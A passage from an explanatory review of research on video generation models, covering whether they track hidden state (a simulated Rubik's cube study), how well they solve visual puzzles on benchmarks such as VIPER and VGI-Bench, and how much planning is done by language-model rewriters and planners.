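2. Turning the left face moves it down to the lower corner nearest the front. It is still out of view.
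3. Turning the front face carries it up onto the top face, at the front left, where the camera can see it again.

That position on the top face should now be green. A model that copied the opening picture would make it white, and one that followed the first turn but missed the second turn's effect on the hidden face would make it orange. Except by chance, a model would make it green only if it had accounted for all three turns.

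Guo and colleagues trained their models from scratch on up to 8 million simulated videos, showing each video once. They trained an autoregressive and a bidirectional version at each of seven sizes, from about 20 million to about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The main results come from 100 test videos whose sequences of turns did not appear in training. Software read the sticker colours in the first still frame after each turn, and a frame counted as correct only if all 12 visible stickers were right.

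### Right shape, wrong colours

The models learned to draw a convincing cube long before they learned to place its stickers correctly. Guo and colleagues measure training in PF-days. One PF-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second, which on their assumptions takes about two days on a single Nvidia H100 chip. One model with 270 million parameters drew a convincing cube after 0.034 PF-days. In the example they show, it needed about 17 times as much training to get all 12 stickers right.

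Models could also carry out a turn correctly on a cube whose stickers were already wrong. In a separate test, an autoregressive model made the correct ninth turn in 80.6% of videos, but the stickers were correct afterwards in only 0.3%. A viewer checking whether the video followed the prompt would see the right face turning in the right direction.

Larger models eventually did better but needed far more computation. At roughly 0.1 PF-days, the autoregressive model with 70 million parameters got 44.6% of frames right, while the one with 1 billion got 0.3%. The larger model reached 83.7% at 3.14 PF-days. More data alone brought diminishing returns. A model with 120 million parameters improved only from 48.1% to 49.3% when the data increased from 5 million to 8 million videos.

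These averages include the early turns, which are much easier. After 5 million videos, the largest autoregressive model got 71% of frames right overall but only 10% after the ninth turn, so at most a tenth of its videos were correct throughout. Part of this drop comes from the model building on its own mistakes. When Guo and colleagues gave it the true video up to the start of the ninth turn, its accuracy on that turn rose to 45%, which means it still failed more than half the time even with a correct record of what the camera had shown.

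Prediction loss, the flow-matching error on videos held back from training, was a poor guide to which of several models of different sizes tracked the cube best. After 1.5 million videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter one, but it got only 3.7% of frames right, compared with 41.0% for the smaller model. For any one model, loss and accuracy generally improved together.

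The bidirectional models did worst. Guo and colleagues tested 265 saved versions of them, and none produced a video that was correct after all nine turns. This fits a theoretical argument that generating all frames together limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out in sequence, but the next experiments complicate that explanation.

### Where the difficulty lies

Showing the whole cube made the task much easier for an autoregressive model. In a separate experiment with 270-million-parameter models, Guo and colleagues added a second view so that all six faces were visible. The autoregressive model's average frame accuracy rose from 34.7% to 93.4%, and its accuracy after the ninth turn rose from 1% to 88%, even though all 24 stickers now had to be right. The model could evidently learn how turns move the stickers when it could see all of them. The bidirectional model's average accuracy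 rose less, from 27.9% to 42.9%, and its accuracy after the ninth turn was 0% with either one view or two.

Guo and colleagues then replaced the pictures with colour labels. They trained networks with only 2.8 million parameters to predict the colours of the 12 visible stickers over 20 turns instead of nine, with the other 12 stickers still hidden. The autoregressive network got every step right in 92.8% of 10,000 tests. The bidirectional network did so in 99.85%, so predicting all the steps together does not in itself prevent success on this task. The colour networks also had a more direct training signal, because they were penalised only for wrong stickers, whereas a video model's loss covers the whole picture.

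Adding that signal to a video model raised average frame accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3% with the same 3 million training videos. Before generating each latent frame, the modified model, which had 20 million parameters, predicted the colours of all 24 stickers from the prompt and the video so far. Training penalised wrong colours, and the model used its predictions for the visible stickers to guide the next frame. A video-only model with 550 million parameters reached about the same accuracy, 67.1%, but used 30 times as much computation.

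The method depends on a simulator that supplies the true colour of every hidden sticker. Ordinary footage has no labels for anything out of view, and no fixed list of facts to track. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their sticker labels may not generalise and propose looking for representations that do.

Other developers move the hidden state out of the video model. In *StateCraft* (2026), a language model updates a written record of the state and a video model draws the result. One small test used a switch that controls the light in a room outside the camera's view. For each environment, the system needs a list, made in advance, of what the record should contain. *WorldRuler* (2026) uses explicit rules to update the state of each object, then corrects the picture during denoising to match. Such systems could make generated worlds more reliable, but the language model or the rules do the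 tracking, so their successes are not evidence that a video generator can do it alone.

### What the cube can show about commercial models

The cube study is strong evidence about causes because Guo and colleagues could change one thing at a time and check every answer exactly. It shows that a video model can learn realistic appearance and correct motion without learning the underlying state, and that lower loss doesn't rule out this failure. Realistic video is therefore not reliable proof that a model of any size tracks hidden changes.

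The percentages don't carry over to commercial models, because the cube models were trained only on cubes, while commercial models learn from huge collections of varied video. That training might teach them to keep track of hidden things in general, or it might strengthen a tendency to treat hidden things as unchanged. Nine turns in 3.3 seconds is also unusually demanding, and many everyday scenes would need only a rough sense of something like how fast a jug fills. Guo and colleagues say they did not set out to benchmark frontier models.

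Their results also don't establish how much more training would be enough. They fitted curves to the autoregressive models' results and extended them to estimate the compute needed for 98% average frame accuracy. The estimate is about 24 PF-days when the curve is fitted to the final third of the best results, but more than 400,000 when it is fitted to the middle third.

There is little direct evidence on the effect of scale. Lu and colleagues found that the returned-state score fell from 0.66 to 0.62 between versions of the open model Wan with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters. This is a single small difference, based on the minority of videos in which the target left and came back clearly enough to judge. Commercial clip generators produce an even smaller share of usable videos because they tend to keep the subject in view. The target left and returned in only 3.3% of videos from Kling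 2.6 and 6.3% from Hailuo 2.3. STEVO-Bench gives better evidence on commercial models, but the ones it tested, Veo 3, Sora 2 Pro and Genie 3, are all from 2025. None of these studies includes Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 or Genie 4, so it is unknown whether the newest systems still leave things unchanged while they are out of view.

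## Can video generators solve visual tasks they were not trained for?

Video generators can solve some visual tasks they weren't deliberately trained for, but they often reach the right result through impossible steps. In a 2026 test that checked the whole video, the best model scored 51 out of 100 with partial credit, but only 14% of its videos reached the goal without breaking a rule.

### What Veo 3 could do

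*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Veo 3 by giving it a starting picture and a written instruction and treating the resulting video as its answer. To test edge detection, for example, the researchers asked it to turn all edges in a photograph into black outlines while the objects faded away. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, generated 18,384 eight-second videos. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each and judged the results by eye, and they measured seven tasks on larger sets of problems.

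These tests are called zero-shot because the model attempts each task from a prompt alone, with no training on that task. Google did not set out to teach Veo 3 to solve mazes, but its training footage may well include animated mazes, so the tests may not be strictly zero-shot.

Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the frames of a video could serve the same purpose, which they call chain-of-frames. On this view, a model that generates a video of a circle moving through a maze finds the route by generating each step of it. The comparison is loose because a language model finishes each word before it starts the next, while a bidirectional video model works on all the frames together.

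Veo 3 was strongest on tasks close to ordinary image processing. It sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 attempts and outlined edges in 11. It was much less reliable on tasks with several steps. It drove a robot to a blue area in 7 of 12 attempts, led a mouse through a maze to cheese in 2, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in 1.

Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has an ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that the ability is reliable. Their conclusions therefore depend heavily on what counts as success. When they asked for a person to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium, the person got it out with a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but only 1 of the 12 showed this without something passing through the glass.

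### Mazes, mirror images and analogies

In the maze test, Veo 3 had to move a red circle along white corridors to a green circle. Software tracked the red circle frame by frame and rejected any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal changed. With ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes, while its predecessor, Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, solved 14%.

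Wiedemer and colleagues also gave the mazes to two models that do not generate video. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text, but fell behind on 9×9 mazes and generally struggled with mazes given as images. Nano Banana, Google's image editor, drew the whole route in a single image. It matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed every irregular, hand-drawn one.

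The Nano Banana result matters for chain-of-frames because, if a model that outputs one picture can solve rectangular mazes just as well, solving them doesn't require working through a sequence of frames. The irregular mazes are better evidence that video helps, although all 40 came from flipping and rotating ten drawings.

In the symmetry test, the model was given a picture of a grid with a coloured pattern on its left half. It had to complete the mirror image on the right with every cell correct. Veo 3 did far better than Veo 2 or Nano Banana, but its success depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. The table gives the share of patterns Veo 3 completed in one attempt for five of the ten wordings that Wiedemer and colleagues compared.

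| Instruction, shortened | Recognisable shapes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly reflect the pattern, keeping the original unchanged | 48% | 68% |
| Reflect the pattern | 28% | 40% |
| Fill in the cells one by one | 32% | 12% |
| Complete the pattern in a smooth, realistic animation | 12% | 4% |
| Time-lapse of an artist drawing a symmetrical pattern | 8% | 20% |

The gap between the best and worst wording was 40 percentage points for shapes and 64 for random patterns. With only 25 patterns of each kind, chance probably widened both gaps a little, but it can't fully explain them.

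Veo 3 did best when prompted to make the reflection appear instantly, and did much worse on random patterns when prompted to make it appear cell by cell. If frames worked as reasoning steps, the cell-by-cell prompt should have worked better. The prompts also differ in other ways, and Wiedemer and colleagues report that step-by-step instructions do help with mazes. Still, on this task Veo 3 seems to have done best when it treated the problem as a single edit to a picture.

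The analogy test showed an object and a changed version of it, then asked the model to change another object in the same way. Veo 3 could apply a change of colour or size. On reflections and rotations, Veo 2 and Veo 3 both scored below the one in three expected from guessing. Taking the majority answer from several attempts lowered these scores further, which means the errors were systematic. Veo 3 tended to reflect or rotate the object about the wrong axis, while Veo 2 usually copied it unchanged.

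### What ten attempts can hide

The 78% for mazes is a pass@10 score. In general, pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.14$ and ten attempts, this gives $1 - 0.86^{10}$, or about 78%. A model that solved each maze only one time in seven would therefore get the same pass@10 score as Veo 3. A model that always solved 78% of the mazes and never solved the rest would also score 78%. The pass@10 score alone is consistent with any average single-attempt success rate from about 14% to 78%.

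Random guessing can also produce a high score when ten attempts are allowed. In another of the measured tests, Veo 3 had to take between one and nine animals out of a photograph and line them up, and software counted them. Veo 3 reached up to 93% with ten attempts, but picking a number from one to nine at random would give the right count at least once in ten attempts about 69% of the time.

*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for one, four and eight attempts on the same problems. The last column shows the score that eight attempts would reach if every problem were equally hard for the model.

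| Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 8 attempts, if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 20.3% | 34.3% | 43.2% | 84% |
| Sora 2 | 23.3% | 46.1% | 58.6% | 88% |

Both models fall far short of the figures in the last column. They solve some problems fairly often and others almost never, so extra attempts mostly solve the easier problems again. After eight attempts, Veo 3.1 had produced valid solutions to fewer than half of the problems.

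A high pass@k is still useful when a fast and reliable checker exists, as it does for mazes, because software can generate ten videos and keep one that works. Wiedemer and colleagues expect methods like this to raise performance, as they have for language models. Without a checker, the user can't tell which of the videos to trust.

### Which frame is the answer?

A video contains many frames, so a tester has to decide which to score. When a task's answer was an image, Wiedemer and colleagues used both a last-frame score, which is based only on the final frame, and a best-frame score, which is the highest score of any frame.

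Last-frame scoring can be too harsh, because Veo tends to keep things moving after it has completed the task. A pattern completed correctly at second three may have changed by second eight. Wiedemer and colleagues found that giving the model something harmless to animate, such as a spinning colour wheel in the corner, helps keep the solution still. Best-frame scoring avoids this problem but is too generous, since picking the best frame requires already knowing the answer.

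Under either rule, the score doesn't depend on how the video reached the graded frame. This matters a great deal for a maze, though hardly at all for sharpening a photograph. Wiedemer and colleagues checked every frame of their maze videos, but many later tests scored only one frame.

### Right ending, wrong route

Li and colleagues measured how much difference this makes on 50 problems from existing tests, chosen because the process matters. They scored the same videos twice. Veo 3.1 solved 66% of the problems and Sora 2 solved 70% when scored on the last frame, but 30% and 24% when scored on the whole video. They call the difference outcome-hacking, though the term suggests an intention to cheat that a video model need not have.

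The full benchmark, VIPER, has 309 problems from 16 tasks, including chess, dice rolling, mazes and written mathematics. GPT-5 judges each video from one frame per second. A video passes if at least one of these frames meets the goal and all of them obey the rules.

| Model | Reached the goal in some frame | Reached it and broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 20.3% |
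| Wan 2.6 | 42.6% | 18.6% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 41.1% | 9.5% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 27.5% | 8.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | 26.6% | 7.7% |

Veo 3.1 reached the goal more often than Sora 2, but Sora 2 more often reached it without a violation, so their ranking depends on the measure. Even the scores in the stricter column may be too high. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of frames given to the judge, Veo 3.1's score fell from 20.3% to 15.4%, presumably because many violations last less than a second. Sora 2's score fell only to 21.9%.

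The models also have very different strengths, so their overall scores predict little about how they will do on a particular task. Sora 2 passed 58.3% of the symbolic problems, which mostly involve writing out a solution on a whiteboard, while Veo 3.1 passed 13.3%. On planning tasks, such as moving objects or following a map, Veo 3.1 passed 41.0% and Sora 2 passed 15.1%.

Picture quality is an even poorer guide to correctness. *ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored video models on 20 kinds of problem, from sorting rubbish to solving equations. The first column below is a score out of 100 for how clear and free of glitches the video is. The last column is the share of final frames that match the correct answer.

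| Model | Visual quality of the video | Progress towards the solution | Correct final frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 85.5 | 34.8 | 10.1% |
| Veo 3 | 85.3 | 31.9 | 8.4% |
| Kling 1.6 | 77.0 | 9.6 | 1.6% |
| Wan 2.2 | 67.0 | 7.4 | 1.1% |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 63.5 | 9.2 | 4.8% |

Kling 1.6 makes fairly good-looking videos that almost never end in the right answer. Part of this gap between appearance and correctness comes from the scoring. The judge also marked the final frames pass or fail for picture quality, and only 20.0% of Sora 2 Pro's passed, although its videos as a whole scored 85.5. The model may often have spoiled its own work by continuing to animate. If so, the middle column is the fairer measure of what Sora 2 Pro can do, but its score there is still low.

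Nano Banana Pro, a newer version of Google's image editor, produced the correct picture for 46.4% of the same problems, more than four times Sora 2 Pro's rate. Many of these tasks require only a finished picture, which favours a model that produces a single image. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that generating intermediate frames makes the final answer more likely to be right.

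Task length also matters. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, using six generated videos per problem. Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches, zoom in on a clearly visible object and carry out a single folding step. On long routes with many junctions, it took wrong turns, jumped between places and showed no sign of an overall plan. In one task that required handling a particular cucumber, it generated a new one instead.

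The team turned these cases into a benchmark, MME-CoF, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score six models from 0 to 4. Sora 2 came first with 1.72, and Veo 3 got 1.45. Sora 2 scored 2.32 for visual stability but only 0.59 for following the instructions. MME-CoF has 59 problems, and none of its five scores directly measures whether the answer is right, so it is mainly useful for its descriptions of where Veo 3 failed.

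### Testing the whole process with realistic pictures

Many earlier tests used line drawings, puzzle grids and diagrams, which look little like the footage that video models learn from, so a failure might come from the unfamiliar style. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to reduce this problem. It has 27 tasks and 810 problems, nearly all of which show something a person might film.

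The maze, for instance, is a room seen from above, with low wooden walls on a carpet, where a toy car has to drive to a red mat. In another task, the model has to pack a beach bag with sunscreen and a towel but leave out an open parasol and a full glass of lemonade. Other tasks include untangling cables, folding plastic tiles into a solid shape and solving the Tower of Hanoi, which requires moving discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

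Each task has three levels of difficulty and should fit into a clip of 5 to 10 seconds. Before accepting a task, He and colleagues tried two of its easiest problems on several leading models. They kept the task only if at least one model succeeded and at least one failed, and otherwise changed or dropped it. As a result, the benchmark is good at separating models, but its scores don't estimate how many visual tasks in general a model could do.

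A video's score combines how far it got with how well it kept to the rules. A judge first rates completeness $C$ as 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial success or 1 for full success. It then goes through a checklist of $N$ rules and counts the violations $x_i$ of each one:

$$\text{score} = C \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{x_i + 1}$$

Because the two parts are multiplied, a video can't score well by staying still, which breaks few rules but completes nothing, or by jumping to the goal.

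The maze checklist has five items, one of which is that the car ends up on the mat. If the car drives correctly through half the maze and stops, completeness is 0.5. Four checklist items score 1 and the other scores 0.5, for an average of 0.9. Multiplying the two gives the video a score of 0.45. A model that never finished a maze could therefore score 45 out of 100, so He and colleagues also report strict success rates, which count only videos with full completeness and no violations.

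| Model | Organising objects | Events over time | Puzzles | Handling objects | Overall score | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 60.8 | 45.3 | 44.6 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 14.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 41.6 | 40.3 | 50.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 12.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 52.9 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 44.0 | 9.5% |
| Sora 2 | 43.9 | 34.8 | 29.5 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 6.2% |
| Gen-4.5 | 46.9 | 34.8 | 22.9 | 45.0 | 36.6 | 5.3% |
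| Wan 2.7 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 24.5 | 47.1 | 35.7 | 7.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 45.9 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 21.4 | 30.2 | 10.4 | 24.4 | 21.6 | 2.3% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 1.0% |

To save money, He and colleagues ran only half of the problems. When they ran the full set for five models on six tasks, scores rose by about two points on average, and only the two weakest models, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, swapped ranks.

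Seedance 2.0 has the best overall score, but MiniMax-H3, which He and colleagues class as open-source, comes second and leads on puzzles. This seems to conflict with their statement that commercial models consistently do better than open ones. Seedance seems to have improved quickly. Version 1.5 passed less than half as many problems as Veo 3.1 in VIPER, and version 2.0 is 19 points ahead of the same Veo model in He and colleagues' benchmark. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

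Strict success falls sharply as tasks get harder. On object-handling tasks, Seedance 2.0 fully solved 40.0% of easy problems, 11.4% of medium ones and 5.7% of hard ones. Newer models may not have closed this gap, since Zhang and colleagues found that both Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.5 had near-zero strict scores on multi-step puzzles.

### What goes wrong

He and colleagues group the failures into three types. In a physical collapse, objects pass through each other, vanish or ignore gravity. In one video, a laptop tilts upwards while a cup on its lid stays where it is. In a rule violation, the video can look natural but shows something the prompt forbids, as when cars that must stay on their own coloured tracks leave them and cross walls. In an object or state inconsistency, the scene does not match what came before. For example, a second car appears halfway through a maze, or a piece returns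 to its position before the last move.

The last type resembles the memory failures in earlier sections, except that it happens in full view. It is also the most damaging for long tasks, because each step in a puzzle starts from the position the previous step left. The other two types can occur in a single movement.

### People, and the automatic judge

People had a strict success rate of 97.1% on the same tasks. They could solve all the easy problems, and their lowest rate was 84.4%, on the hardest puzzles, where they miscounted moves or misjudged how pieces would fit. The tasks are evidently clear and within ordinary human ability.

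The gap between the human score of 97.1% and Seedance 2.0's 14.0% is misleadingly large, however. People drew their answers on the picture or described them aloud, and He and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it substantially achieved the goal. They did not have to produce a video in which the carpet kept its pattern and the walls stayed still. A person who had to animate the solution frame by frame would make many more mistakes. The participants were also co-authors of the paper, with a background in computer science. A fairer comparison would check only whether the car's route or the order of moves was correct.

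The model scores depend on Gemini 3 Flash, which judged every video. It samples two frames per second to rate completeness and four to check for rule violations, then rechecks suspicious moments at eight. Four people ranked sets of three videos to test the judge, which gave more than 1,100 pairs with a clear human preference. Gemini favored the same video as the human rankers in 73.2% of these pairs. Other judge models agreed with them less often, including Claude Haiku 4.5 at 47.9%.

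An agreement rate of 73.2% is good enough to compare models over hundreds of videos, but it leaves a lot of doubt about any one video. He and colleagues also removed pairs on which two people disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge. More importantly, the test covers which of two videos is better, whereas the strict success rate depends on whether a video is flawless. A single false alarm on any checklist item turns a success into a failure, and a violation missed between two sampled frames can turn a failure into a success. The preference test doesn't show which error is more common, so the 14.0% could be too high or too low.

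### Do the failures come from bad prompts?

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that any measured score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A maze could be shown as a black-and-white grid, a video game or a furnished flat seen from above, and a model that fails with one version may succeed with another. Their results lend this argument some support. Changing the prompt's wording moved Veo 3's symmetry score by up to 64 points. When the model had to pick out objects in photographs, asking for a green background instead of a white one raised its score from 0.66 to 0.74, which they suspect is due to green-screen footage in the training data.

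He and colleagues tested the effect of visual style directly. They redrew seven of their tasks as line art without changing the problems, then ran both versions on five models. The models' ranking changed noticeably, open models were the most sensitive to style, and the models broke more rules in the line-art versions. A low score on a diagram benchmark therefore partly reflects how well a model handles diagrams.

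Wiedemer and colleagues also expected that adapting the starting picture would become a powerful way to improve results. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) develops this idea by treating the picture as something to optimise, as people already do with text prompts for language models. It suggests that the same approach could extend to several reference images or videos. It leaves open whether optimising the picture will matter less as video models get better at abstract tasks, or more as image editing improves.

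Better pictures and prompts would probably raise most of the scores in this section, but several results suggest that the scores would still be far from perfect. VGI-Bench already uses realistic pictures and detailed instructions, yet the best model tested on it has a strict success rate of 14.0%. Prompts that gave the full solution brought only limited gains. When Li and colleagues added the rules of each task to Veo 3.1's prompts, its score rose from 20.3% to 22.7%.

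In more than a third of its videos on VIPER, Veo 3.1 reached the goal but broke a rule on the way. It had evidently interpreted the picture and the request well enough to show the right result, so an unfamiliar visual style is a poor explanation for these failures. Style also doesn't explain why Veo 3 fails on line drawings in some tasks but not others, since the mazes in its 78% result were plain black-and-white grids.

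A prompt can also give so much help that a correct answer no longer shows the video model can solve the task. When a maze diagram is redrawn as a carpeted room, the model still has to find the route. Adding an arrow at each junction would also raise the score, but the model would then be following a route that someone else had found.

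## How much of the planning is done by a language model?

On written questions such as arithmetic, a language model seems to supply nearly all of the answers, and the video model only draws them. The language model's role is less clear in mazes and other spatial puzzles, and some evidence suggests that video models solve a few themselves. In long films made of many shots, language models write the plan and often manage the memory too.

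### The hidden rewriter

Many video services use a language model to expand a user's short request into a detailed description before the video model receives it. This usually leads to a better clip, but it also makes test results hard to interpret. If a user asks for a solved Sudoku, the language model may work out the digits and list them in the description, so the video model only has to draw them.

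Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3 through a Google service that has a rewriter of this kind. They treated the rewriter and the video generator as one system, and they acknowledge that the Sudoku solutions probably came from the language model. For the robot navigation, maze and symmetry tasks, they also gave the starting image to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and found that it could not reliably solve them.

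That makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the rewriter solved these three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro may not be the model that rewrites the prompts. Veo 3 wasn't reliable at robot navigation either, and a rewriter that found the route about half the time could explain its result. Gemini also did better on mazes given as text than as images, so part of its difficulty was reading the picture. A rewriter could also help without solving the whole puzzle, for instance by mentioning that the robot has to go around a wall. Most of the other tasks had no such check.

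### Turning the rewriter off

A more direct test is to run the same video model with and without its rewriter. Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thinking with Video* after finding that Sora 2 was surprisingly good at mathematics. It spoke the right answer to 98.9% of a sample of school maths problems. But in 115 videos with correct answers, taken from several subjects, the written working was fully correct in only 14% and unreadable or illogical in 43%.

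The researchers couldn't control any rewriter inside Sora 2, so they tested Wan 2.5, whose rewriter can be switched off. Wan's final frame showed the right answer to 78.4% of the school maths problems with the rewriter on and 0% with it off.

In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in November. Each problem was a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box. Wan 3.0 wrote the right answer on 83.3% of cards when its rewriter was on, but on none when it was off. MiniMax-H3, which had the best puzzle score in VGI-Bench, got 98.3% right from rewritten prompts. When Chu and colleagues deleted only the answers from those prompts, the model got none of the arithmetic or factual questions right.

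Wan 3.0's score of zero partly reflects a more basic problem. Without the rewriter, it also failed to copy a string of characters printed on the card, and instead left the box empty or scribbled in it. The deletion test is better evidence about reasoning because MiniMax-H3 still had a detailed prompt.

The cause seems to be how these models are trained, rather than any limit on reasoning in pictures. Chu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch that take in and produce only images. One with 130 million parameters solved 78.6% of new word problems when it wrote out its working over successive frames, but only about 1% when it had to give its answer in a single frame.

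### Puzzles that are hard to put into words

Sora 2's results on visual puzzles look quite different from its results in maths. It solved 13.3% of the mazes in Tong and colleagues' test, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, solved none. Tong and colleagues also gave Sora 2 multiple-choice puzzles that people would normally judge by eye, such as finding which point a reflected ray of light will pass through. Sora 2 both marked its choice in the picture and spoke it, so they could score the two answers separately.

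| Task | Answer in the picture | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 75.7% | 98.9% |
| Puzzles judged by eye, all types | 40.2% | 28.0% |
| One of these puzzles, Arc Connect | 68% | 12% |

Sora 2's spoken answers to the visual puzzles were much worse than its drawn ones, though in maths they were at least as good. If a rewriter had solved the puzzles in words, the spoken answers should have been at least as good there too, so the video model probably does some of the solving. However, Sora 2 may also have had trouble naming an option it had marked correctly. Running the mazes with the rewriter on and off would be a better test, but none of these three studies did that.

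### When the prompt contains the solution

He and colleagues tried the reverse on seven VGI-Bench tasks by putting the full solution in the prompt. One maze prompt listed the car's six steps: down, down, right, right, right, down. A sorting prompt gave the order of the moves and the slot for each piece. They ran these prompts on HunyuanVideo-1.5, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.7 because many other commercial systems rewrite prompts out of view, which would have confounded the results.

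The prompts helped some models a little but hardly helped HunyuanVideo-1.5. Generating a valid process is evidently a bottleneck even when the planning is done for the model.

He and colleagues point out that some solutions are hard to describe precisely. In their prompt for untangling cables, for example, they ask the model to lift one cable over the other at each crossing, but they can't easily specify every hand movement. This difficulty doesn't explain the failures on mazes, because six words give the complete route. The model still has to match each word to a distance in the picture, though, so it may sometimes misread the directions rather than draw them badly.

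Hints can also introduce new errors. *MME-CoF-Pro* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that text hints raised Veo 3.1's reasoning score by 4.5 points and Sora 2's by 7.6, but all seven models tested became less consistent. In one video, the hint called for an elf to move, and the model added a second elf to do it.

### Planning one action at a time

A language model can also give the video model one step of the plan at a time. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CollabVR*, built a system in May that works this way:

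1. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looks at the task and the clips accepted so far, and writes an instruction for the next action only.
2. The video model receives this instruction and the latest frame, and generates a clip a few seconds long.
3. Gemini watches the clip and accepts or rejects it. If it rejects the clip, it gives a reason and suggests a correction.
4. After a rejection, the software adds the correction to the instruction and the video model tries again, with up to three attempts per action. After an acceptance, the last frame of the clip becomes the starting picture for the next action.
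5. The loop ends when Gemini judges that the task is complete, or after three planned actions.

Kim and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. Gen-ViRe has 72 tasks, many of which take several steps, and VBVR-Bench has 500 synthetic puzzles, most of which take one step. VBVR-Wan2.2 is the open model Wan 2.2 with further training on puzzles. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | VBVR-Wan2.2, Gen-ViRe | Veo 3.1, Gen-ViRe | VBVR-Wan2.2, VBVR-Bench |
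|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.391 | 0.481 | 0.671 |
| Gemini picks the best of four attempts | 0.438 | 0.509 | 0.707 |
| CollabVR | 0.531 | 0.550 | 0.757 |

CollabVR beat the best of four attempts while generating less video. Its Gen-ViRe scores may be too high, because Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the actions, checked the clips and also scored the final videos. But its score also rose on VBVR-Bench, which uses fixed rules instead of a judge.

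On Gen-ViRe, planning without checking raised VBVR-Wan2.2's score to 0.511, while checking without planning raised it only to 0.436. On VBVR-Bench, where there is less to plan, checking helped more. Planning one action at a time scored 13% higher than writing the whole plan in advance, for about the same amount of generated video. A plan written in advance doesn't change when a clip turns out differently than expected.

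In this system, the video model never has to plan more than a few seconds ahead. It also doesn't have to remember earlier clips, because Gemini has the whole history and the video model receives only the latest frame. The higher scores are therefore evidence about the combined system, but weak evidence about whether the video model itself can plan. They also show that outside planning has limits. The smallest gain on Gen-ViRe was in visual analogies, which require a single change that can't be split into easier steps. If the video model can't draw that change, the planner can only have it try again.

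### A teacher that doesn't give the answer

*VLMs are Good Teachers for Video Reasoning via Adaptive Test-Time Optimization* (Cheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to check the video model's work, but not to provide a plan. For each problem, the vision-language model writes one question about the goal and usually one to three about the rules, all worded so that the right answer is yes. For a maze, the questions might be "Does the ball reach the green square?" and "Does the ball stay clear of the walls?"

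The video model makes a rough draft of the video in one denoising step, and the vision-language model calculates the probability of answering yes to each question. With $M$ questions about the rules, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(\text{yes}_{\text{goal}}) - \tfrac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P(\text{yes}_m)$$

The software traces this quantity back through the vision-language model and the draft to find which changes to the video model would reduce it. It then adjusts a small set of added weights and makes a new draft. It repeats these steps about 16 times on average on VBVR-Bench, and then the adapted model generates the full video. Each problem starts with a fresh set of added weights.

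Cheng and colleagues applied this method to a fast, 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 and compared the method with others that took about as long. RULER-Bench contains more general tasks, such as correcting a hand with six fingers, and scores them out of 100.

| Method | VBVR-Bench | RULER-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.666 | 46.4 |
| Best of five attempts | 0.683 | 49.1 |
| Vision-language model watches and rewrites the prompt | 0.634 | 50.3 |
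| Vision-language model as teacher | 0.781 | 68.2 |

The video model does more of the planning here than in CollabVR, because it never receives a route or a list of actions. It still depends on the teacher to recognise a good solution, and for the VBVR-Bench tests it had already been trained on 30,000 similar problems. Training a single model for all the problems with the same kind of feedback raised the VBVR-Bench score only to 0.688, so most of the improvement came from adapting the model to each problem.

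The teacher's visual perception is now the main limit. In a human check of 200 videos, Cheng and colleagues counted 47 failures, down from 106 without the teacher. In 38 of the 47, the teacher's questions were right but it missed a visible mistake.

### Who remembers the characters in a long film?

Systems for making long films divide the work in a similar way. In *VideoMemory* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2026), a language model first turns a short synopsis into a list of shots. For each shot, a second component lists the characters, props and places that have to appear, and looks for a stored reference picture of each. The pictures are ordinary image files with labels such as "Anna_1985". If Anna is 60 in a later shot, an image generator draws her at that age from her earlier pictures, and the system stores the new picture too.

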